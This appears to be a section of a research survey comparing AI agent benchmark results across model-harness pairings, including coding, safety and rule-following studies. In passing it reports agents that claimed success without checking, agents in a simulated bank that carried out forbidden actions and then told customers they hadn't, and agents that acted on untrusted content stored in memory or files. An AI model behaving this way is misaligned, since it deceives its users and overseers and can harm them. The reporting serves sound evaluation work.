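Kimi's attempts at one image-editing task show the difference. In both Pi and openJiuwen, Kimi started the program GIMP with a script that had no quit command. In Pi, GIMP waited until the 40-minute deadline, and the run produced no image. In openJiuwen, the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out what was wrong, checked the image and finished in 11 minutes. Kimi was partly lucky, because GIMP had saved the image before it hung.

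The second cause was repeated malformed requests. OpenHands ends a run when the model keeps repeating an action that fails. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had kept sending an edit request without the required content. Only one of the runs scored above zero. Kimi didn't get stuck this way in OpenJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

The third was the limit on response length. Pi ends the run when a response reaches the limit, while OpenHands lets the model continue. OpenJiuwen prompts the model to continue and keeps the model's unfinished reasoning. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

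These causes explain Kimi's results better than Claude's. Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenHands, and most of that drop remains unexplained.

The study has other limits. Li, Zhou and colleagues counted one run per task and repeated runs only after infrastructure failures, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary between reruns. They also didn't match all the settings. They raised OpenHands's output limit above its default, and they assembled the openJiuwen agent themselves from the framework's parts. On TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench, their openJiuwen agent also told the model how much time was left. Kimi's Terminal-Bench score in Pi is low partly because the connection to its provider failed during 25 of 62 runs, which the researchers scored as failures.

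### Two studies in which the harness seemed to matter less

*Beyond Final Scores* found the same model ranking in three harness settings on its 36 AI research tasks, with three runs each. The settings were Claude Code for every model, each maker's own harness, and OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, GPT-5.5 second and Kimi-K2.7-Code third. Claude led GPT by about 6 to 8 points, and GPT led Kimi by about 4 to 8. The order was also the same when only the best of the three runs counted.

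This test is smaller than it sounds, because three models make only three pairs and Claude, whose own harness is Claude Code, ran in only two harnesses. The average ranking was stable, but the order reversed on some kinds of work. On seven model-development tasks, GPT led Kimi by 5.6 points in Claude Code and trailed it by 10.7 in OpenCode. On four GPU programming tasks, GPT led by 10.7 points in Claude Code but trailed by 1.2 when each model ran in its own maker's harness. With so few tasks, these reversals could be due to chance, but a team that does only one kind of work shouldn't rely on the overall ranking.

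Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agents' Last Exam* that the model matters about three times as much as the harness. Their benchmark, from which ALE-CLI comes, consists of long professional tasks that often need both graphical software and a command line. In the OpenClaw harness, the best model, GPT-5.5, fully solved 21.1% of tasks and the weakest, Grok 4.3, fully solved 4.3%, a range of 16.8 points. GPT-5.5's result varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.7's varied by 7.2 points across three.

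Those ranges depend on which models and harnesses the researchers tested. The models ranged from weak to very strong, while the harnesses were all established products or closely related to one. The harness comparison also covered only two models. The main results table includes a third, GPT-5.4, which solved 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw, 11.8% in ALE-Claw and 7.2% in Codex. That 13.3-point range is nearly as large as the range across models.

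GPT-5.4 also led Opus 4.7 by 5.4 points in OpenClaw but trailed it by 6.6 in ALE-Claw, the researchers' own simplified version of OpenClaw. The order of two models can therefore change even between closely related harnesses. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, led Opus 4.7 in all four harnesses that ran both, although its lead in Cursor was only 0.3 points.

The five models that Li, Zhou and colleagues tested on ALE-CLI were closer in ability. Changing the model within a harness moved the average score by 8 to 15 points, and changing the harness for a given model moved it by 6 to 16. These scores include partial credit, so the sizes aren't directly comparable with Sun, Han and colleagues' figures, but they show that the three-to-one ratio doesn't hold for all work of this kind.

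### When a ranking survives a change of harness

A large gap between the models, tool calls that work in every harness, and enough runs to average out noise should each make a ranking more likely to hold across configurations. The published scores allow a rough test of all three.

To see whether the size of the gap between two models matters, we can take every pair of models on a benchmark and check whether the same one was ahead in all four shared harnesses. The table splits each study's pairs in half by the gap between the two models' average scores across those harnesses. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one of the studies in the table, ran four models in four harnesses on four benchmarks, with four attempts per task.

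| Study | Gap that divides the halves | Same order throughout, larger gaps | Same order throughout, smaller gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | About 5 points | 13 of 15 pairs | 4 of 15 pairs |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | About 9 points | 9 of 12 pairs | 3 of 12 pairs |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | About 5 points | 11 of 14 pairs | 3 of 14 pairs |

The order held for 33 of the 41 pairs with larger average gaps and 10 of the 41 with smaller ones. Part of this difference comes from the method, because a reversal in one harness pulls the average gap towards zero. Rerun noise is also more likely to reverse close pairs than distant ones. Still, the pattern appears in all three studies, and results from two others are consistent with it. In *OfficePrism*, Kimi K3's worst result in any harness (66.7%) was better than Kimi K2.6's best (66.0%). *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026)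 ran five models in three harnesses on questions for general-purpose assistants. By its estimates, GPT-5 was narrowly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in two harnesses and behind it in the third, while Claude Haiku was far behind both in all three.

However, an evaluator with only one harness doesn't know the average gap, and a large gap in that harness can be misleading if a model's tool calls are failing there. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' data on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, there are 12 cases where one model led another by at least 10 points in a shared harness. Comparing each pair in the other three harnesses gives 36 comparisons, and the order was the same in 25. Ten of the 11 disagreements come from Kimi's low scores in OpenHands, the harness where it kept sending malformed edit requests. An evaluator who checked the logs for failed tool calls would have had reason not to trust those gaps.

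Random variation between runs doesn't explain much of the disagreement between studies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made four attempts at every task and still found large reversals. On LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 tasks that require planning over a long context, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 29.0% to 12.7% in Pi but lost 50.7% to 87.0% in Codex. With 300 attempts per configuration, this variation is very unlikely to explain either gap.

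The same benchmark shows that the best harness can carry over between models even when a ranking doesn't. All four models scored highest on LOCA-Bench in Codex. But on a 45-task version of SWE-bench, Codex was the best harness for two of the models and the worst for the other two. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also chose a harness for each of three models using only the other two models' results across six benchmarks. This method picked OpenCode every time, and OpenCode was the best harness for two of the models and close to the best for the third.

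The three conditions therefore explain only part of the disagreement. They fit the stable lower places on Terminal-Bench, the reversals among closely matched models and Kimi's results in OpenHands, but they don't explain why Claude and GPT swapped places on Terminal-Bench even though GPT led by an average of 13 points across the four shared harnesses. Working tool calls don't guarantee stable scores either. Averaged over four benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Flash ended 91% to 94% of its attempts normally in each of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' harnesses, but its LOCA-Bench score ranged from 20.7% to 50.7% across them.

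It is also unclear from the conditions whether the stable ranking in *Beyond Final Scores* was more than luck. Its gaps were 4 to 8 points, gaps of that size sometimes reversed in the other studies, and three pairs are too few to rule out luck. Until someone can predict these reversals, an evaluator can't safely assume that a ranking from one harness holds in another. Hardy and colleagues' finding that inter-scaffold reliability varied widely between benchmarks supports the same conclusion.

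## Whether findings about tools, failures and safety hold across configurations

Many evaluations test whether a change to an agent, such as a new tool, an instruction file or a safety check, improves it, rather than which model is best. A change can help by the same amount in two configurations with very different scores, so the ranking reversals between harnesses aren't enough to show whether a change will have the same effect in another configuration.

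Configurations should be compared by the effect of a change within each one, which is the score with the change minus the score without it on the same tasks. The effect transfers if it has the same sign and a similar size in another configuration. If only the sign agrees, a change that helps in the first configuration also helps in the second, but the gain there may be too small to justify it.

Showing that two effects differ takes more data than finding either one. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tasks in each of two configurations, once with a change and once without it, and 14% of the outcomes flip. Each effect then has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the change adds 6 points in one configuration and 2 in the other, only the first effect is significant, so the evaluator may conclude that the change works only in the first configuration. But the 4-point difference between the effects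 has a standard error of about 3.1 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Measuring the difference as precisely as a single effect takes twice as many tasks in each configuration.

### Instruction files in Claude Code and Codex

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are the most common addition developers make to a coding agent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, on real changes from three Python projects. Each agent worked without the project's instruction file, with the whole file in its prompt, or with reference pages it could look up. Each agent attempted every task three times in each condition, and hidden tests determined whether each attempt passed.

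| Condition | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

With the whole file in the prompt, Claude Code had one more pass out of 45 and Codex had one fewer out of 51. Neither effect is detectable, but the test was small. In Khatri's simulations, a test with 17 tasks would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. The two null results are therefore weak evidence that the finding transfers from one product to the other, since a file that added 5 points in one and nothing in the other could easily have produced them.

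Most of the tasks could not have shown an effect, because the agent always passed or always failed them. The borderline tasks, which an agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, varied by agent. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were borderline for only one of them. An evaluator who picks borderline tasks using one configuration may therefore have few informative tasks in another, and could wrongly conclude that an effect does not transfer.

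Khatri also read the attempts that narrowly failed and found design and coding errors rather than missing facts about the project. Rerunning two of those tasks with the file never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

The file may have changed how Claude worked on opshin, a compiler project. Opshin's file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. Codex took about as long with the file as without it. Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards and had only five opshin tasks to go on, so the pattern needs a new test.

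### Shortening old tool results

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) provides a clearer case of transfer. It compares two settings of Yuj, a harness Lewis built. In the plain setting, the model receives the full conversation, and the run stops when the conversation fills the context window. The other setting shortens old tool results once the prompt takes up half the window. It keeps the newest four results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, cutting more as they age. It also tells the model to try something else when it repeats a failing command and guards against a few predictable command errors.

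Lewis developed this package with one Qwen model, then tried it unchanged on three more open-weight models. Each model attempted the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a small context window of 20,480 tokens.

| Model | Solved, plain setting | Solved, with the package | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43 | 72 | +17.2 |
| Devstral | 22 | 53 | +18.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 32 | 54 | +13.0 |
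| Nemotron | 16 | 25 | +5.3 |

Every model solved more tasks, but the size of the gain varied. Devstral gained more than three times as much as Nemotron, whose gain was just short of statistical significance.

The package helped less in larger context windows. With Qwen3.6 on the same tasks, the agent solved 29 more tasks with the package at 20,480 tokens, 11 more at 43,008, and one fewer at 262,144. On 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the package raised the number solved from 31 to 72 in a 49,152-token window, but in the widest window the agent solved 101 without it and 99 with it. The package mostly prevents runs from failing when the window fills, so it helps little when the window seldom fills. FeatureBench was a partial exception. Even in the widest window, the package increased the share of required tests that the agent's code passed, though the agent completed no more tasks.

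The plain setting is also a weak baseline because it stops at the limit. Claude Code and Codex compact the conversation near the limit instead, so Lewis's package would probably gain less over them. Lewis ran each setting once and tested the package as a whole, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from shortening. Hu and colleagues found that a different form of context compression lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on ProgramBench, so the effect of one compression method may not predict the effect of another.

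### Planning, tools and model strength

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose context management, planning and tools could each be changed separately. They ran three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Its results on context management agree with Lewis's, though it used a different harness and mostly different models. Context management added 35.7 points on SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token window and 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window, averaged over the four models and several methods. In the smaller window, combining shortening with summaries added 11.8 points for the smallest Nemotron and 49.2 for the largest. Without context management, most runs overflowed and every model scored below 13%. The strong models gained more because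 they could solve more of the tasks once they could finish. Testing only the weakest model would have underestimated the effect.

The effects of planning and tools followed other patterns. The planning feature makes the model keep a task list, which the harness shows it on every turn. For tools, the study compared a command shell alone with a full set that also had separate tools for reading, editing and searching files. The table shows the effect of adding each feature, in points.

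| Model | Planning, SWE-bench | Planning, Terminal-Bench | Full tool set, SWE-bench | Full tool set, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +11.6 | +4.5 | +15.0 | +10.1 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | −2.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +4.5 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | −2.0 | −1.1 | −3.6 | −5.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | −0.4 | −2.3 | +23.2 | −6.7 |

Only five of these 16 effects are statistically significant: planning for the smallest Nemotron on SWE-bench, and the full tool set for the smallest Nemotron on both benchmarks and for the largest Nemotron and Mistral on SWE-bench. The small losses from planning could all be noise, but its savings are clearer. On SWE-bench, planning cut the cost per task from $3.31 to $2.33 for the largest Nemotron and from $4.65 to $3.14 for Mistral, mainly because the models stopped rechecking finished work.

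The smallest Nemotron needed the full tool set because it kept calling tools that the shell-only version didn't have. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended with such a call. The largest Nemotron could combine several steps in one shell command and did better without the extra tools.

Mistral's results show that a model's strength alone doesn't predict how file tools affect its score. On SWE-bench, it solved about as many tasks as the largest Nemotron but depended heavily on the file tools, and a third of its shell-only runs ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens in a shell, it scored higher without the extra tools. The effect of tools can therefore differ between kinds of task even when the model and harness stay the same.

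The strongest models in the study solved about 69% of SWE-bench Verified, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed over 90% of the tasks in Liu and Han's tests, so extending the trend to the best commercial models would be a guess.

### Whether failures follow the model or the harness

Evaluators often want to know why an agent fails as well as how often. If the model causes a failure, a new harness won't fix it. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested whether failures come from the model by running three open-weight models in six open-source harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The study sorted the 1,100 failed runs into five types. The table shows each type's share of a model's failures across all six harnesses.

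| Type of failure | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled, repeated itself or ran out of budget | 57% | 30% | 21% |
| Edited a relevant file but got the fix wrong | 27% | 36% | 35% |
| Edited only the wrong files | 6% | 9% | 19% |
| Claimed success without adequate checks | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Lost the run to a tool or environment fault | 5% | 13% | 5% |

The models clearly differ, but the averages hide large differences between harnesses. Qwen3-Coder stalled or ran out of budget on about 74 of the 100 tasks in SWE-agent and 12 in OpenHands. GLM and Devstral each did so on about 17 tasks in SWE-agent, so neither Qwen3-Coder nor SWE-agent alone explains the 74. Devstral had the same problem on about 39 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 3 in OpenHands. Vats and Golev also saw failure types change with the harness, though they tested only two models.

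These counts are approximate. Two AI models labelled the failures and disagreed on 29% of them, and a further review settled those cases. Each configuration attempted each task only once. The harnesses also had different step and time limits, some of which Zhao and colleagues changed during the study, so a strict limit may account for some of the runs in the first row.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reduced the role of luck by making four attempts at every task. They also separated two questions that a pass rate combines: whether the run ended normally with a result the grader could read, and whether that result was correct. For the first, they calculated how far each pairing departs from what its model and harness would predict:

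interaction = pairing's rate − model's average − harness's average + overall average

A value of zero means that the pairing's rate matches the one predicted from the model's and harness's averages. An average near zero can still include large deviations on individual benchmarks. Kimi K2.7 in Codex averaged +0.1 points over six benchmarks, but it was 17.6 points below the prediction on the 45 hard SWE-bench tasks and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench.

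Runs also failed at different points in different harnesses. DeepAgents lost nearly ten times as many runs to crashes and other abnormal endings as to results that the grader couldn't read, while in Codex the two were about equal. A developer can use this to decide where to start looking, but a run can end normally and still score poorly. On ClawMark, a set of office tasks spread over several simulated days, Kimi ended every run normally in Codex but scored 12.0, while in OpenCode it ended 88% of runs normally and scored 70.4.

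Kimi sometimes planned an action in its reasoning and then did nothing, but this fault can't explain the low scores. It occurred in 40.5% of Kimi's ClawMark runs in Pi, where Kimi also scored about 12, and in none of the runs examined in OpenCode. However, the runs in Pi without the fault scored almost as badly. A failure can be common in a weak configuration without being the reason it scores poorly. Fixing the fault and rerunning the same tasks would show how much it contributed.

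### Safety scores in simple harnesses

Safety evaluators face the same problem when they test a bare model and someone else deploys it as an agent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared 60,112 scored answers from six models, each tested directly and through three simple harnesses. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) and whether the model refuses the right requests.

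Two of the three harnesses each lowered measured safety by an average of 0.8 points, within the ±2 points that Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible. One let the model reason and use tools in a loop, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. The third harness, map-reduce, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call and combines the replies.

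Even the direction of map-reduce's effect on sycophancy depended on the model. On the same questions, measured safety fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4, an open-weight model. An evaluator who tested map-reduce only on Llama 4 would have recommended it for Claude, where it made measured safety much worse.

Part of the effect may come from the test rather than the models' behaviour. Map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so only the final call received them. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that asking the same sycophancy questions in open-ended form raised the safety score by 19.6 points, though the two forms also used different scoring methods. A harness that changes the form of a question can therefore change the safety score without changing how safe the model is.

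The near-zero averages for the other two harnesses don't show that real agents are as safe as bare models. In the tool loop, the model called a tool in only 24% of the runs with usable records, and the rest amounted to a single model call with a different prompt. The models also had no files to delete or accounts to change. Gringras concludes that developers need to test safety in each configuration.

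### Harmful outcomes in real coding agents

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 pairings of 11 models and five harnesses on 212 coding tasks, each containing a safety risk. The agents ran in isolated containers where they could do damage, and programs then checked the files, records and services for actual harm. Each task also had a harmless version, so that an agent couldn't appear safe just because it was unable to do the work.

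Each configuration attempted every task and its twin four times each. A task was included only if the agent passed the twin all four times, and it was classed as harmful if any of its own four runs was harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks for six of the models.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | Not run | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 |
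| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8 | 63.6 | Not run | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.8 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 46.9 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 94.4 |

GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 look equally safe in mini-SWE-agent, but in Claude Code GLM caused harm on twice as large a share of tasks as Opus. GLM's rate was higher still in Codex. Feng and colleagues suggest that Codex's instructions to keep working until the task is finished can lead a model to proceed after recognising a risk. That may have happened in some runs, but it doesn't explain GLM's result, because the other models in the table did at most slightly worse in Codex.

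Feng and colleagues also conclude that the harness matters more for the safety of stronger models, because with those models the same task more often caused harm in one harness but not in another. The overall rates don't show this pattern. The stronger models' rates, excluding GLM-5.3, varied by 6 to 15 points across harnesses, and the two weakest models' rates varied by 8 and 11. The weakest models were unsafe in every harness.

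*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how untrusted content that an agent saves in its memory, skills or files can cause an unsafe action in a later session. It scored agents from 0 to 100 on 328 cases, with more points for stopping the harmful influence earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3 in Codex and 39.4 in Claude Code. It committed a confirmed violation in 4.0% of the scored cases in Codex and 16.9% in Claude Code.

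Each case ran only once, but a difference that large is unlikely to come from variation between runs. It may partly reflect poor integration between the model and the harness. Feng and colleagues chose not to run GPT models in Claude Code because it discards the models' hidden reasoning between steps. If this also happened in HarnessSafe, GPT-5.6 Sol was working without its reasoning from earlier steps.

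With Claude Code as the fixed harness, six models scored between 22.7 and 58.7. The two open-weight models, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.6, committed violations in about 54% and 53% of cases, compared with 1% to 25% for the four commercial models. Using an open-weight model as a stand-in for the commercial ones would have greatly overstated their danger. In V3AST-Bench, Kimi K3 caused harm less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in every harness that ran both, so a similar substitution could have understated the danger. Evaluators therefore can't correct an open-weight model's harm rate by assuming that it is always too high.

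Both studies switched off approval prompts or used the most permissive settings that allowed unattended runs, so the harm rates they report may be higher than those of the same products with normal safeguards.

### Rule-following in a simulated bank

Some safety failures involve no attacker. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, asked agents to handle ordinary and impatient customers of a simulated bank while following its rules on loans, refunds and transfers. Four open-weight models ran in five harnesses on 156 cases. A case was correct if the agent did nothing forbidden and refused nothing it should have done.

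Three of the harnesses each changed one thing about a standard tool loop. The table shows how each change affected the share of correct cases, in percentage points.

| Model | Second copy reviews every action | Rules available only by search | Long customer history in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +8.3 | +5.1 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +3.9 | −7.6 | −1.2 |
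| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.6 |

The reviewer's effect is the most likely to transfer across configurations, at least in direction. Over all four models, the reviewer cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agents refuse more permitted requests. It used about 1.8 times as many input tokens.

Making the rules available only by search seems to have helped one model and hurt another, but it is uncertain whether harness effects differ between models. Huyut's test of the model–harness interaction gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold. If the harnesses had the same effect on every model, results at least this uneven would appear about 7% of the time.

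Some errors appeared in every harness. Agents often miscounted the 14 days that a customer has to withdraw from a loan, and they got only 67% to 71% of the withdrawal cases right, depending on the harness. The reviewer didn't help, probably because it was the same model and made the same mistake. A failure that appears in several quite different harnesses is more likely to be caused by the model.

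An exploratory analysis found that in 26% of violations, the agent carried out a forbidden action and then told the customer it hadn't. Evaluators should score the actions recorded in the action log rather than what the agent wrote.

### What a cheap open-weight configuration can screen

Testing every proposed change on a commercial model is expensive, so evaluators often try changes on an open-weight model first. How far they can rely on those results for the commercial model depends on the kind of finding.

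| Finding | What an open-weight test can provide | What to check in the commercial configuration | Evidence of open-to-commercial transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context handling | Whether it helps when the window fills | How often the window fills, and whether the change beats the product's own compaction | Not tested in these studies |
| Planning and tool sets | The effect for models of similar strength | Both the sign and the size | Not tested in these studies |
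| Instruction files | Whether the agent follows them at all | Success, time and cost, on tasks that are borderline for that agent | Not tested in these studies |
| Failure types | Problems to look for in the logs | Whether they occur, and how often | Not tested in these studies |
| Safety effects of a harness | Harnesses and safeguards worth trying | Every harm rate, with the safeguards that users will have | Mixed |

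None of the coding studies tested its changes or failure types on both open-weight and commercial models. Lewis, Fan and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues used only open-weight models for these tests, while Khatri used only commercial ones. Lewis also ran GPT-5.5, but only to check that the plain setting behaved much like mini-SWE-agent.

The safety studies tested both kinds of model. In Gringras's study, results clearly failed to transfer between Llama 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The V3AST-Bench results are more encouraging. OpenCode had a lower harm rate than mini-SWE-agent with nine of the 11 models, including Kimi K3 and all four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator who compared the harnesses using only Kimi would therefore have picked OpenCode, which also did better with the commercial models. Using GLM-5.3 would have led to the opposite choice, because its harm rate was 15.8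 points higher in OpenCode. The comparison is imperfect for the Claude models, because they passed fewer of the harmless twins in OpenCode and so had fewer tasks counted.

Screening is safer for finding promising changes than for rejecting them. In the study by Fan and colleagues, replacing the full tool set with a shell lowered the smallest Nemotron's score on SWE-bench by 15 points but raised the largest one's by 3.6 and halved its cost. An evaluator who tested only the smallest model would have rejected a change that helped the largest. Trying a change on two open-weight models of different strength is inexpensive and can expose such a reversal. If the two models' results disagree, neither reliably predicts the effect on the commercial model, and the evaluator should test the change there directly.

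## How to choose the set, step by step

After settling on a claim, an evaluator still has to choose which models to pair with which harnesses. How these pairings relate to each other matters as much as how good each one is, because the evaluator can identify the cause of a difference between two configurations only if they share a model or a harness.

### How researchers choose now

Baltes and Treude surveyed 325 experiments, of which 226 compared harnesses or harness settings. In 191 of these, at least one comparison changed only the harness. The other 35 never changed the harness alone, so their results can't be used to determine how much the harness contributed.

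Changing several things at once isn't always a mistake. In 115 experiments, at least one comparison changed both the model and the harness. In 50 of those, the researchers credited their agent as a whole, and 43 of those 50 also included a separate comparison that changed only the harness. Researchers specifically credited the harness in only seven of the survey's 298 mixed comparisons, and they gave no cause for the result in another 118.

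Three recent studies show the main ways of choosing a set. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four commercial coding products on 94 business tasks, such as screening job applicants and choosing parts for an order. They chose 14 of the 24 possible pairings based on how widely people use them and how much they cost to test. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
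|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | Not run | 49.9 | Not run |
| GLM-5 | 48.7 | 49.9 | Not run | Not run |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 | Not run | Not run |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.9 | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 54.9 | Not run |

The gaps are in sensible places because every model ran in Claude Code and Opus ran in every product, so readers can compare six models in one harness and one model in four harnesses. The extra pairings also help prevent the serious error of assuming that a model's lead in one harness holds in others. Opus led GPT-5.2 by 25 points in Claude Code but by only about 6 in Codex and Copilot. Cursor ran only with Opus, so its score could reflect either a good harness or a good match with that model. Lu and colleagues repeated only one configuration. Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks,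 which could have favoured it.

*Skill Roulette* plans a full cross, in which every model runs in every harness. It will measure how often agents load a relevant skill, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. Each model will run in its maker's harness, a rival's harness and two neutral ones. The eight pairings can show whether an effect depends on the model, the harness or a particular combination of the two.

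Pairing every model with every harness multiplies the number of trials each experiment needs. The largest experiment in the plan has 16 versions of a skill's name and description, four kinds of task, eight configurations and ten repeats, for 5,120 trials. The whole study needs 20,400. The two configurations that pair a model with a rival's harness go through a translation service, while the other six connect directly, so a poor result in those two could come from the translation.

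The plan also uses one configuration, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, to check the materials before the experiments begin. The agent has to load the right skill in all 60 trials for each kind of task, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%. If it fails a trial, the researchers look for a fault in the wording or setup, revise the task or skill, and test again. This prevents badly written tasks from obscuring an effect, but it may also leave tasks that suit Claude Code better than the other harnesses.

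A mixed design includes vendors' products and also runs a few other harnesses, each with the same few models. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to improve Python code without breaking it. It ran Codex and Claude Code with one model each, and the open-source harnesses Aider and mini-SWE-agent with the same three models. In Aider, 59% to 67% of valid outputs passed the checks for broken code, compared with 5% to 12% in mini-SWE-agent. Because the gap appeared with all three models, the choice of model can't explain it. Claude Code led Codex 70.0% to 64.8%, but that difference could come from the harness or the model, because both differed.

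Even crossing models with harnesses can't show whether a harness is weak or its setup is faulty. With GPT-4.1, mini-SWE-agent had a pass rate of exactly 4.8% in all five runs, and the outputs that passed showed no measured improvement. Such uniform failure is a reason to check the adapter before blaming the harness.

### Why unrelated pairings can't show a cause

Suppose an evaluator can run only three configurations and picks Kimi K3 in Claude Code, GLM-5.3 in OpenCode and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. In the general-task results that Yao and colleagues published, these score 60.0, 70.3 and 69.8. GLM in OpenCode beats Kimi in Claude Code by 10.3 points, but the evaluator can't tell how much of that gap comes from the model and how much from the harness.

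The third configuration doesn't help. Three scores give two independent differences, but the evaluator needs four: two between the models and two between the harnesses. Running more tasks would only make the estimates of those two differences more precise.

Yao and colleagues ran the full grid, so we can look up the missing scores.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 |
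| GLM-5.3 | 68.7 | 70.3 |

The order in which the model and harness are changed affects which one seems to explain most of the gain. Starting with Kimi in Claude Code, moving to OpenCode gains 9.5 points, and then replacing Kimi with GLM adds only 0.8. If GLM replaces Kimi first, that change gains 8.7 points, and then moving to OpenCode adds only 1.6.

Both calculations are correct. Three of the four pairings score about the same, and Kimi in Claude Code scores unusually low. An evaluator with only the original three scores could have wrongly blamed either Kimi or Claude Code. Unrelated pairings are still the right choice for a buyer who is comparing finished products and doesn't need to know why their scores differ.

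### Four designs for the same money

The table compares four designs with a budget of 1,800 trials.

| Design | Configurations | Trials in each | What the evaluator can estimate | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pairings | 3 | 600 | Which of the three does best | Whether the model or harness caused it |
| Anchor, with one part changed at a time | 3 | 600 | One change of model and one change of harness | Whether either effect holds away from the anchor |
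| Full cross of two models and two harnesses | 4 | 450 | Both effects and their interaction | Which feature of a harness caused its effect |
| Orthogonal design with five harness components | 18 | 100 | The average effect of each component | Effects that depend on a combination of components |

In an anchor design, every other configuration differs from one central configuration in a single part. The smallest version has three configurations, so it takes as many runs as three unrelated pairings. With Kimi in OpenCode as the anchor, for example, the evaluator would add GLM in OpenCode and Kimi in Claude Code. From these three, the evaluator would learn that the models do about equally well in OpenCode and that Kimi does badly in Claude Code, but not whether GLM does badly there too.

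Adding GLM in Claude Code completes the cross and makes it possible to answer that question. It also uses the trials better, because all 1,800 contribute to each average effect. For pass-or-fail tasks with success rates near 50%, and ignoring the precision gained from comparing the same tasks, the standard error is about 2.9 points for each effect in the anchor design and 2.4 points for each average effect in the cross. The interaction, which is the difference between the harness's effects on the two models, has a standard error of 4.7 points, so a small cross can detect only a large interaction.

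Reasoning effort is also part of a configuration. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 50 computer-use tasks, in which agents operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. At low effort, Luna scored 75.6% in Codex and 61.8% in a simpler harness that calls the model directly. At medium effort, the order reversed, with 67.6% in Codex and 75.6% in the simpler harness. An anchor design run at one effort level may therefore give the wrong answer for another.

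An orthogonal design suits an evaluator who can modify the harness and wants to know which component matters. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into its system prompt, tool interface, tool outputs, context management and workflow. With three versions of each, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses, and the paper selects 18 to train models in.

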